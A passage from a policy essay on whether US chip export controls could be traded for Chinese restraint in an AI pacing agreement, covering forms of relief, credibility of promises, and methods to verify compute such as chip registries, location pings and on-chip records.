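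This asks much less of Beijing than pacing does. China could keep trying to catch up, and its government has its own reasons to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. But Washington might then be loosening controls in exchange for something China would do anyway. Mallaby himself thinks Beijing will probably restrict models as capable as Mythos at home, but he says it might still let Chinese companies publish the weights abroad, where any damage would fall on other countries. An agreement could fill that gap, but it is a narrower one, and looser chip controls would meanwhile speed up the Chinese labs.

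Mallaby's view that the controls only slow China "a bit" implies that Washington would lose little by lifting them, but it also suggests that Beijing would gain little. Relief could matter much more to Beijing than to Washington only if the controls hurt China in ways that do little for the United States. Mallaby thinks they do, since they have badly disrupted some of China's most important companies without preventing it from building powerful AI. If he is right, they are close to the ideal bargaining chip. McGuire, his colleague at the Council, told him that the shortage would hurt China more as models needed more compute, in which case Washington would be giving up the controls too early. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a different problem with him. A treaty would struggle to define what it forbids, because the same AI model can serve harmless and dangerous purposes, whereas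 anyone can tell a warhead from a power station.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could regain access to advanced chips if others could verify their assurances. The paper concedes that the agreement might encourage countries to smuggle chips and make their own, and that critics could say it unfairly divides countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. It answers the charge that the agreement would antagonise China by arguing that the current controls offer no way to regain access.

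### What Washington could offer

Beijing has complained about several kinds of restriction, which differ a good deal in what lifting them would be worth and also in how easily Washington could reimpose them.

| Form of relief | How much Beijing seems to want it | Whether Washington can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Companies want them, but the government promotes domestic ones | It can stop new sales, but delivered chips work for years |
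| High-bandwidth memory | Strongly, until Chinese suppliers can meet demand | It can stop new sales, but China can stockpile |
| Chipmaking tools | Probably more than anything else | Hardly, though the tools need parts and servicing |
| Remote access | Companies want it, but depending on it is risky | Almost immediately |
| Removal from the Entity List | Strongly for a few large firms | Quickly on paper, but firms keep what they have bought |

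**Finished chips** are the most obvious offer, but possibly an overrated one. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* records that in September 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American idea of keeping China dependent on US technology clashes with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. But Beijing may want both the chips and self-reliance. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, its strategy is to keep buying the best American chips while building up its own industry. If so, it would accept the chips and carry on as before, so Washington would need a written Chinese commitment to restraint first. The best chips also may not be on offer. David Feith of the Hudson Institute notes that the Trump administration's headline policy is still to keep Nvidia's most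 advanced products out of China.

**High-bandwidth memory** fits better with China's plans because Huawei needs it to make Chinese AI chips, so Beijing would have little reason to refuse it. Washington might hesitate to offer it, since each shipment would strengthen a competitor to Nvidia as well as a rival government. China would also probably stockpile the memory, as it did before the December 2024 rules.

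Relief from the controls on **chipmaking tools** would be worth the most to China over time. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said in remarks published by Covington (2026) that these controls hold back China's ability to make advanced chips at all, let alone in large numbers. Easing them would permanently improve China's position without a deal, so if the deal later collapsed, the United States would have much less leverage than when it started. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to agree.

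**Remote access** is the easiest to withdraw, as BIS has just shown, so Beijing would be reluctant to give up much for it.

The Entity List allows smaller steps, because Washington can remove one company at a time. Taking a minor research institute off the list would concede almost nothing. Removing Huawei, which has been on it since 2019, would be a major concession, and removing the chipmaker SMIC would in practice mean easing the controls on chipmaking tools.

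The relief Beijing values most is therefore mostly relief that Washington can't take back. A Chinese planner would rather have a lithography machine than a rental contract partly because Washington can't turn the machine off.

Giving China more compute would also make violations of a pacing agreement more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a government that starts to cheat can reach the old frontier sooner, even though nobody's models have improved. Chips supplied as relief would add to that growth. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, looser American policy leaves China with more than three times as much compute in 2030. If China secretly diverted the same share in each case, a training run that took ten months with the smaller stock would take three with the larger. The United States would have seven fewer months to detect the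 cheating and respond.

Washington could avoid this problem by offering something other than hardware. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a frightened China threatens war over American progress towards superintelligence. The United States agrees to slow down under Chinese monitoring, and might also give China its previous generation of models or a direct share of the economic gains. Access to models would not add to China's compute, and Washington could cut off that access if the models stayed on American servers. But access might make distillation easier.

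### Whether Washington would trade

Jake Sullivan's position rules out trading relief from the controls for Chinese restraint. In 2025, he told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", because frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender. The Trump administration was using the controls in trade talks at the time. Sullivan made no exception for a deal that secured Chinese restraint on AI, though someone who refuses to trade security for soybean sales might accept one. If future administrations share his view, the controls will serve only to deny China the technology.

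The Trump administration has been more willing to trade relief from controls, but for money from American companies rather than Chinese restraint. In August 2025, it allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government could extend to other products. Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), and he later approved the more powerful H200. China promised nothing about AI in exchange for this relief.

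A pacing deal would also bind American companies, and the administration has shown little interest in that. In September 2026, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold the labs accountable but also to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports their remarks and cites experts who dismiss both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. A deal has some support outside government. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to raise pacing at the September AI dialogue with Beijing, though it mainly called for the two sides to define urgent dangers together and share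 safety research.

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. Both parties welcomed the original rules, and the Republicans wanted more. AI Central describes the Chip Security Act of March 2026, a bill to put tracking technology in exported chips, as a response to Trump's loosening of the controls. In April, the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch told the House panel on China that supplying China with leading AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). The White House has resisted some of this pressure, and opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones (Mintz, 2025).

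Under current law, a president could trade away most of the controls without permission from Congress, because BIS wrote the rules and can rewrite them. Cremean (2025) finds that courts defer to agencies on export controls, so opponents would have difficulty blocking the change in court. A later president could reverse it just as freely, and neither Nvidia nor a Chinese customer could expect a judge to enforce the original promise.

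The controls have also become hard to predict. In January 2026, Estevez expected no significant changes that year because of the truce between Trump and Xi. But BIS loosened the H200 rules that month and cracked down on remote access in November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the November rule gives the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wide discretion over which buyers will face extra safeguards. Earlier in November, Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Chinese negotiators would have to wonder which of them could deliver on a promise, even while both were in office. Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation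 after Nvidia saga* (2026).

### Why a stronger America may be harder to believe

The same things that make a threat convincing can make the accompanying promise less convincing. The political scientist Reid Pauly, in work from 2024 and 2025, calls this the assurance dilemma.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the United States often fails at coercion because of its strength. Others believe a strong state's threats because it can easily carry them out, but it can just as easily make new demands, so a concession may only invite another demand. Mao, for example, stopped believing American promises of restraint once US forces had crossed into North Korea in October 1950, and sent his own army to fight them. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme after 2003 in return for assurances that Washington would not seek to overthrow him, but in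 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that helped to bring him down.

In March 2018 the researchers tested the theory on a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to a fictional American president in a crisis set in 2025. China demands that Washington recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. It promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly told respondents that either China or the United States had military superiority in the area. They also varied whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

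Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to carry out its threat and how likely it was to challenge American forces even if it got the islands. They also chose among four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it whatever the consequences. The table shows the average effects for the 970 respondents with complete data, controlling for characteristics such as age, education and party.

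| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger than the United States | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.35 | −0.25 |

These effects are modest. The largest is a little under half a standard deviation, and Cebul and colleagues estimate that a record of restraint made people about 13 percent less willing to resist. But such a record made China's promise more believable without weakening its threat.

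Greater power made China's promise less believable but still reduced resistance overall, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the promise. McGuire could cite this in favour of a larger lead. However, the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to follow through on the threat, which left plenty of room for extra power to make it more convincing. The researchers note that where a threat is already credible, more power may add little to it while still weakening the promise. That is closer to the situation with chips, since Beijing already believes that Washington will restrict them.

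The results for older, college-educated respondents are less encouraging for a policy of pressure. Cebul and colleagues looked separately at the 296 people over 40 with a college degree, as a rough substitute for policymakers. In this group, the effect of past restraint on willingness to resist was about 50 percent larger, while the effect of power was too small to distinguish from zero. The subgroup is small, and all the respondents were Americans imagining a military threat from China. Chinese leaders might judge an American offer on chips differently, but it would be surprising if a record of broken or kept promises mattered less to them.

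The experiment left out another problem with the chip controls, which is that most of Washington's official reasons for them would remain even if China agreed to slow its AI development. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden's instruction on technological competition with China in general was to "go for the jugular". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that Washington would follow its demand for a slowdown with demands about something else.

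### How much trust a deal would need

In the worked example, China's fallback with the controls in place is 15, and an evenly split deal would give it 35. If China slows its AI development and Washington then keeps the controls anyway, China has given up progress without getting relief and ends up with only 5.

If *p* is the chance that Washington acts in good faith, China can expect 35*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from signing. This is at least as good as its fallback of 15 when *p* is one third or more. In general, the minimum *p* is China's fallback minus its payoff if cheated, divided by its payoff from an honest deal minus its payoff if cheated.

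| Situation | China's share if the deal holds | China's share if cheated | China's fallback | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 35 | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Tighter controls, same offer | 35 | 0 | 10 | 29% |
| Tighter controls, worse offer | 30 | 0 | 10 | 33% |
| Better Chinese chips, same offer | 35 | 15 | 25 | 50% |
| Relief in four steps, cheated at the first | 35 | 12.5 | 15 | 11% |

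Tightening the controls helps only a little. It leaves China worse off without a deal, but it also makes being cheated worse, because China would face the tighter controls after having slowed down. In the second row, the trust China needs falls only from 33 to 29 percent. If Washington also uses its stronger position to get better terms, that improvement disappears. If the extra pressure makes Beijing any more suspicious, a deal becomes less likely than before.

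The one-third threshold could be hard to meet, because an AI agreement might have to outlast several presidents. If each new administration has a 70 percent chance of keeping the deal, the chance that three in a row will keep it is 34 percent. China would collect some of the benefits before a later president tore up the agreement, so it would do better than if Washington cheated from the start. But the years of slower development might be the ones that mattered.

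Washington has doubts too. In the example, a deal gives the United States 65 and its fallback is 45. If China took the relief and kept training in secret, leaving the United States with 25, Washington would need at least a 50 percent chance of Chinese good faith. NIPP thinks the real odds are poor, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. That may be true of limits on training, but the United States would be promising export relief. American courts give the executive wide latitude over that, so Beijing could make much the same complaint about Washington.

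### Making the promise more believable

**Phased relief** reduces how much each side risks at a time. Suppose China slows down in four equal steps and Washington loosens the controls after each. If Washington cheats after the first step, China loses only a quarter of what it would have lost by signing the whole deal at once. It ends up with 12.5, so it needs to see only an 11 percent chance that Washington will act in good faith. Licence quotas and removals from the Entity List would suit this approach, since Washington can grant them in small amounts. China comes out ahead even if Washington cheats at the end, provided it can keep the benefits of each completed step. But if Washington can take everything back, the last step is as risky as signing the whole deal at once, so China would want at least some of the relief to be permanent.

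Washington might prefer a moving limit on chip exports. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* contrasts Biden's fixed performance threshold with the relative approach of keeping China a certain distance behind, to which the second Trump administration has signalled a return. A moving limit would let China buy better chips every year, so it could serve as a schedule for easing controls. But if the distance never shrank, China would be agreeing to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

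Phasing also fails if one side falls behind schedule. In 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Congress was slow to pay for the oil, the reactors fell years behind, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium instead. The deal collapsed in 2002, and each government blamed the other.

**Snap-back clauses** restore the restrictions automatically if the other side cheats. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. Such a clause makes relief safer to give, but it did not protect Iran when the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting Iranian compliance. Iran waited a year and then began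 to exceed the limits on its nuclear programme. China would want an equivalent right to resume AI development as soon as Washington brought back the controls. It could do so easily, since data centres can restart paused training, but it would not recover the lost time.

Legislation would bind future presidents more tightly than a regulation. Congress could require BIS to grant certain licences as long as inspectors certified that China was keeping its side of the bargain. Congress's hostility towards China makes such a law hard to pass, but would also make it more convincing, since Beijing would see that the agreement had won over its most likely opponents. A Senate vote on a treaty would provide limited assurance, because presidents have left treaties on their own authority, including the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

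Congress can also be slow to lift a restriction after the target has complied. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied the Soviet Union normal trade status for restricting emigration, particularly of Jews. From 1994, American presidents certified that Russia was complying in full. Congress did not stop applying the amendment to Russia until 2012, and in the same act it imposed new sanctions over human rights.

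Under **third-party guarantees**, other countries would punish whichever side broke the deal. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that breaking an agreement must have serious consequences, and that these come mainly from the international community. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could reassure countries frightened by its AI, suggests that an agreement between several countries may allow stronger commitments than one government can make alone. It also warns that commitments about how the United States would use powerful AI could help adversaries coerce it.

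Few countries could seriously harm the United States, but the Netherlands and Japan control chipmaking tools that China wants. They could promise to resume selling China those tools if Washington broke the agreement. However, Washington claims jurisdiction over the tools too, so it would have to give up in advance its power to block the sales.

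## Whether export controls build the means to verify an agreement

Phased relief, snap-back clauses and outside guarantees all depend on detecting when one side cheats. Supporters of the controls think Washington is already building the means to do this, because it has to find out where American chips go to enforce its own rules. The controls do produce useful records, but most of them concern third countries, and a US–China agreement would need records from data centres in the United States and China.

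### What inspectors would have to know

To check a cap on training runs, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has, where they are and what they are being used for. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses these questions in roughly that order, because checking the known chips proves little if the list is incomplete.

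Verifiers would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. The chip supply chain is narrower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 verification and enforcement methods, counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that made chips more advanced than 14 nanometres as of 2023.

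**A chip registry** would start at those factories. Monitors would record each AI chip as it was made, and its owners would report every move until it was destroyed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material in much the same way. For chips already in use, governments would declare what they had and inspectors would check the declarations. Cheaters could swap serial numbers, so some researchers want to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits, but this method needs more work.

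**Data centre inspection** needs no new technology, but it is labour-intensive. Inspectors visit, count the chips against the declaration and install security cameras to make sure that no chips leave. According to Ansari, the most demanding kind of inspection is not yet practical. It would involve short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

**Location verification** can show remotely that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be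 in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options, found this option the most promising. It estimates the cost at under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia could add the feature with a firmware update. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Malaysia send the replies for a chip that is actually in Shenzhen.

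**Checking what the chips are doing** is much harder. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which each data centre logs which chips ran which jobs and for how long. Inspectors verify the log, and the operator has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. To verify a job, inspectors can run part of it again. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used in between, so inspectors can repeat one interval and check whether the result matches. But they would be handling the other side's most valuable secrets, so the re-run would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

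A cruder method restricts the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chip that answers users only needs to pass text in and out. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow each group very little communication with anything outside it. The groups could still serve users but would be nearly useless for a large training run, and the inspectors would never see any code. Ansari is more doubtful about these limits, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

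With **on-chip records**, the hardware would log its own activity. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but those counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits, taking up less than 1 percent of the chip, and each would stop working once an authorised allowance of computation ran out. Another would put a separate guard processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it would monitor everything that passes in and out. Neither design is ready for use in a treaty yet.

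Outside signals can provide only some of this information. Electricity meter readings reveal large data centres, but not whether they are training AI or running a climate simulation. Software that analyses power, network and processor use has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

### What the controls already supply

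Ansari finds that the export controls depend on several abilities they do not provide. American officials would have to check who uses a chip after its sale and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop banned users from getting the same compute through the cloud or by combining weaker chips. Even supporters of tighter controls concede that the controls do not provide the first two abilities. Dorsey (2026) wrote of the chips that "We have no idea where they go" in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

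| What inspectors need | What the controls provide | What is missing | Readiness of the method (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of chips | Licence records, customs data, a few dominant suppliers | Chips that stay in the US, Chinese-made chips and smuggled ones | Registry: near-term |
| Their location | Visits to some buyers, Nvidia's tool on some chips | Routine checks, and any checks inside the US | Software pings: near-term; inspections: now |
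| Who uses them | Screening of cloud customers | Ways to catch users who hide behind other firms | Identity checks: near-term |
| What they are doing | Very little | Records that a government cannot forge | On-chip records: need research |

The visits are the best evidence for the premise. After BIS threatened in 2022 to blacklist buyers whose governments blocked such checks, Beijing allowed more visits, and within a year BIS had taken dozens of Chinese firms off its warning list. So pressure, combined with a clear demand and a reward for meeting it, got American inspectors into Chinese sites. But they were checking commercial shipments at sites they had named beforehand, which is very different from searching a secret AI laboratory.

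The November 2026 rule on remote access adds records of who rents compute. Cloud companies already log each customer's chips, hours and network connections for billing. Nvidia now also asks neoclouds (companies that buy its chips to rent them out) for customer lists before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

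On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips. The tool's records feed BIS audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the tool combines reports from the servers with measurements of the delay in their communications.

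Nvidia's location verification tool covers a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement. Ping tests are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and they do not show who is using a chip. The tool also relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

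US export records would lack most of the information a treaty would need. Most AI compute is in the United States, where export rules don't apply, and much of the compute in China was exported there illegally or made in Chinese factories. The records are most complete for countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which would matter for stopping evasion but would not be the main parties to a deal.

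Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate AI compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to let inspectors in. The supply chokepoints also let Washington roughly estimate the most chips China can produce, based on its estimates of how much foreign memory and how many foreign machines China has. Both benefits for verification shrink as China builds its own supply chain.

### The Chip Security Act

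Congress may soon require some of the missing checks. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott had never before signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, but Congress had not published the final text by 4 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

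Scott agreed to attach two other bills. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. These two bills would reduce the president's freedom to offer relief from export controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, while the Chip Security Act would expand what Washington could verify.

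Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the Act offered to the House defence bill in June, gives the fullest picture of its likely terms:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require a security mechanism on advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. It has to show reliably whether somebody has diverted the chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo.
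- Commerce can choose between periodic audits at the buyer's site, written assurances from a company that keeps secure control of the chips, ping tests, and other methods that work as well.
- Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to.
- Commerce must consider stronger mechanisms within two years, and then has up to two more years to require them.
- Nothing in the Act requires physical changes to hardware, or applies to chips in the United States.

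The industry has disputed whether the checks are possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company never put it in writing.

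The Act would create a fairly small bureaucracy. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. The IAEA, for comparison, has about 2,500 staff. Exporters and their customers would do most of the work under the Act. That makes sense for a customs rule, but it makes less sense for a treaty, where the companies might be helping their government cheat.

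*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique of the committee's version by a blogger with no legal training, identifies weaknesses that would also matter for a treaty. Periodic audits give a cheat time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones to prevent similar evasion. If the bill becomes law this month, Commerce could take until December 2027 to require basic mechanisms and until about the end of 2030 to require better ones. Rehman also wants the record of exported chips to be compulsory, because it could later help to verify an agreement. Making it compulsory would cost little and would do more for a future treaty than anything else in the text, but the record would still omit every chip in an American data centre.

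### From export controls to a Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described the export controls of 2022 and 2023 as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" (quoted in Ansari). He considers them mostly successful at stopping the spread of the best chips, despite smuggling through third countries.

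Belfield proposes building four institutions on this foundation. Countries would regulate domestic AI developers according to how much compute they used. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would verify compliance. The United States and its allies would develop frontier AI in a partnership with companies. Finally, the Secure Chips Agreement would replace the ban on chip exports with a negotiated exchange. Chips might carry licences that lapsed after a violation, and the largest training runs might need cryptographic approval from every party before starting.

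This is the most attractive version of the fourth premise, because it gives a country that Washington now shuts out something to gain from accepting inspectors. Huizenga's text would have Commerce recommend where export rules could be looser for chips with security mechanisms. That faintly resembles the same bargain, though nothing suggests that Congress has China in mind.

Belfield concedes that critics could call the arrangement unfair to the countries it excludes, and the nuclear precedent strengthens that objection. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. If the United States had the nuclear powers' role in an AI agreement, its inspectors would see Chinese data centres, but Chinese inspectors would see little in return.

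A pacing agreement would have to be more equal than that. The INF Treaty is a better model, because for 13 years each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. To get similar access to Chinese chip factories and data centres, the US would have to let Chinese officials, or inspectors China trusted, into sites run by companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. The export controls do nothing to accustom AI companies to inspection, though Amodei's plan to embed outside evaluators in them might.

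### The H20 dispute

Beijing has already shown how it may react to tracking designed in Washington. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to meet American export limits, and Washington had only just allowed the company to resume selling it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

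Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such feature and published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill then less than three months old that was meant to make smuggling harder. It had helped Beijing cast doubt on chips that Nvidia was selling legally.

The regulator may not have been entirely sincere about its security fears, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but those fears have some basis. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Several of the designs in Ansari's survey would let whoever issues the licences remotely slow down or disable chips in other countries. Ansari thinks many governments would reject such a power for political reasons even if engineers could make it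 work.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. The bill's text says only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that limits how a chip works, such as a kill switch. It doesn't stop a company from installing one or Commerce from demanding one under another law, so it would not give much reassurance to a Chinese official who read it closely.

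Americans would probably react the same way if the roles were reversed. Washington has spent years removing Huawei equipment from American telephone networks because it fears Beijing could use the equipment to spy. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese-designed location tracker in a data centre it used. A tracking system that one side builds for its own purposes will look like espionage to the other, however limited its functions.

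The dispute also shows why it matters who makes the chips. If Chinese laboratories ran on Nvidia chips, a treaty could in principle use features that Nvidia had installed. But Huawei has no reason to install them, and outsiders know its output only roughly. Epoch AI's central and highest figures for 2026 alone differ by about half a million H100-equivalents. American records will not include the additional chips that Huawei makes in response to the controls.

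Smuggling adds another uncounted stock of chips. Without the controls, those chips would have entered China as ordinary imports, with invoices and serial numbers. The controls therefore increase the number of hidden chips that treaty inspectors would have to find, even though they reduce the total number in China. Washington could reduce the problem with an amnesty that let China declare smuggled chips without exposing their owners to American penalties. This would be awkward for prosecutors, but a registry that left out those chips would be of very little use.

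### How many chips inspectors could afford to miss

A rough calculation shows how complete a registry would have to be. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 100 times the size at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An H100 does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. If a government hid 200,000 of them, they could do 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reach the treaty's limit in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

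IFP counts 4.6 million H100-equivalents for Chinese firms. At Rhodium Group's ratio of 6 to 1, the American stock would be about 28 million. The last two columns of the table give the share of each stock that a registry would have to include to leave no more chips unregistered than the number in the first column.

| Hidden chips | Time for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Coverage needed in China | Coverage needed in the US |
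|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 145 days | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| 79,000 | 1 year | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| 40,000 | 2 years | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Inspectors could tolerate a registry that missed 4 percent of China's chips if they expected to uncover any secret project within about five months, but it would have to miss less than 2 percent if they needed a year. Better algorithms would tighten these limits, because a method that halved the computation needed for a given result would also halve the number of chips a cheat had to hide. China would find it harder to check the United States than the reverse, since the same 200,000 chips are easier to hide in a stock six times as large. A wide compute gap therefore makes it harder for the United States to prove its own compliance.

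Current knowledge is well short of this standard. Epoch AI's low estimate is that 290,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and even that many could complete such a run in about 100 days. A government could also split the run across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a model together, in which case 200,000 chips would need only 40 sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, each site would use around seven megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial city.

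Checking the chips that are on the list would be comparatively easy. Suppose China declared all 4.6 million and secretly used 200,000 of them for the forbidden run. If inspectors could choose chips at random and read a log that nobody could forge, checking about 70 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 200,000. In the United States, where 200,000 chips would be a smaller share of the total, they would need to check about 410. Sampling can't find chips that are missing from the list, so the factory records and the first declaration matter more than anything the inspectors do later.

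The same arithmetic applies to compute accounting. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations takes about 700 million chip-hours, and 4.6 million chips provide about 40 billion chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of those hours, the rest would be enough for almost three forbidden runs. They would have to account for more than 98 percent to rule out even one.

A secret run of this size would need engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom could reveal what a registry misses. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and such methods have a long record in arms control. They would probably work better in the United States than in China, which gives Washington another reason to care about an accurate count.

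### Designs both sides could test

A shared system must not give either government secret control over it. The guard processor is the most promising hardware for this. Its developers recommend building it from open-source designs, so that Chinese and American engineers could both search the blueprints for hidden functions. Because it sits beside the AI chip, it could in principle work with Huawei chips as well as Nvidia chips, and so cover the Chinese chips that American checks cannot reach. If somebody opened the case, it would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Any licence to operate could require approval from several governments, so that Washington alone could not switch off a Chinese data centre.

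Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The developers admit that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari argues that a treaty does not need unbreakable hardware. It may be enough if breaking the hardware always leaves evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

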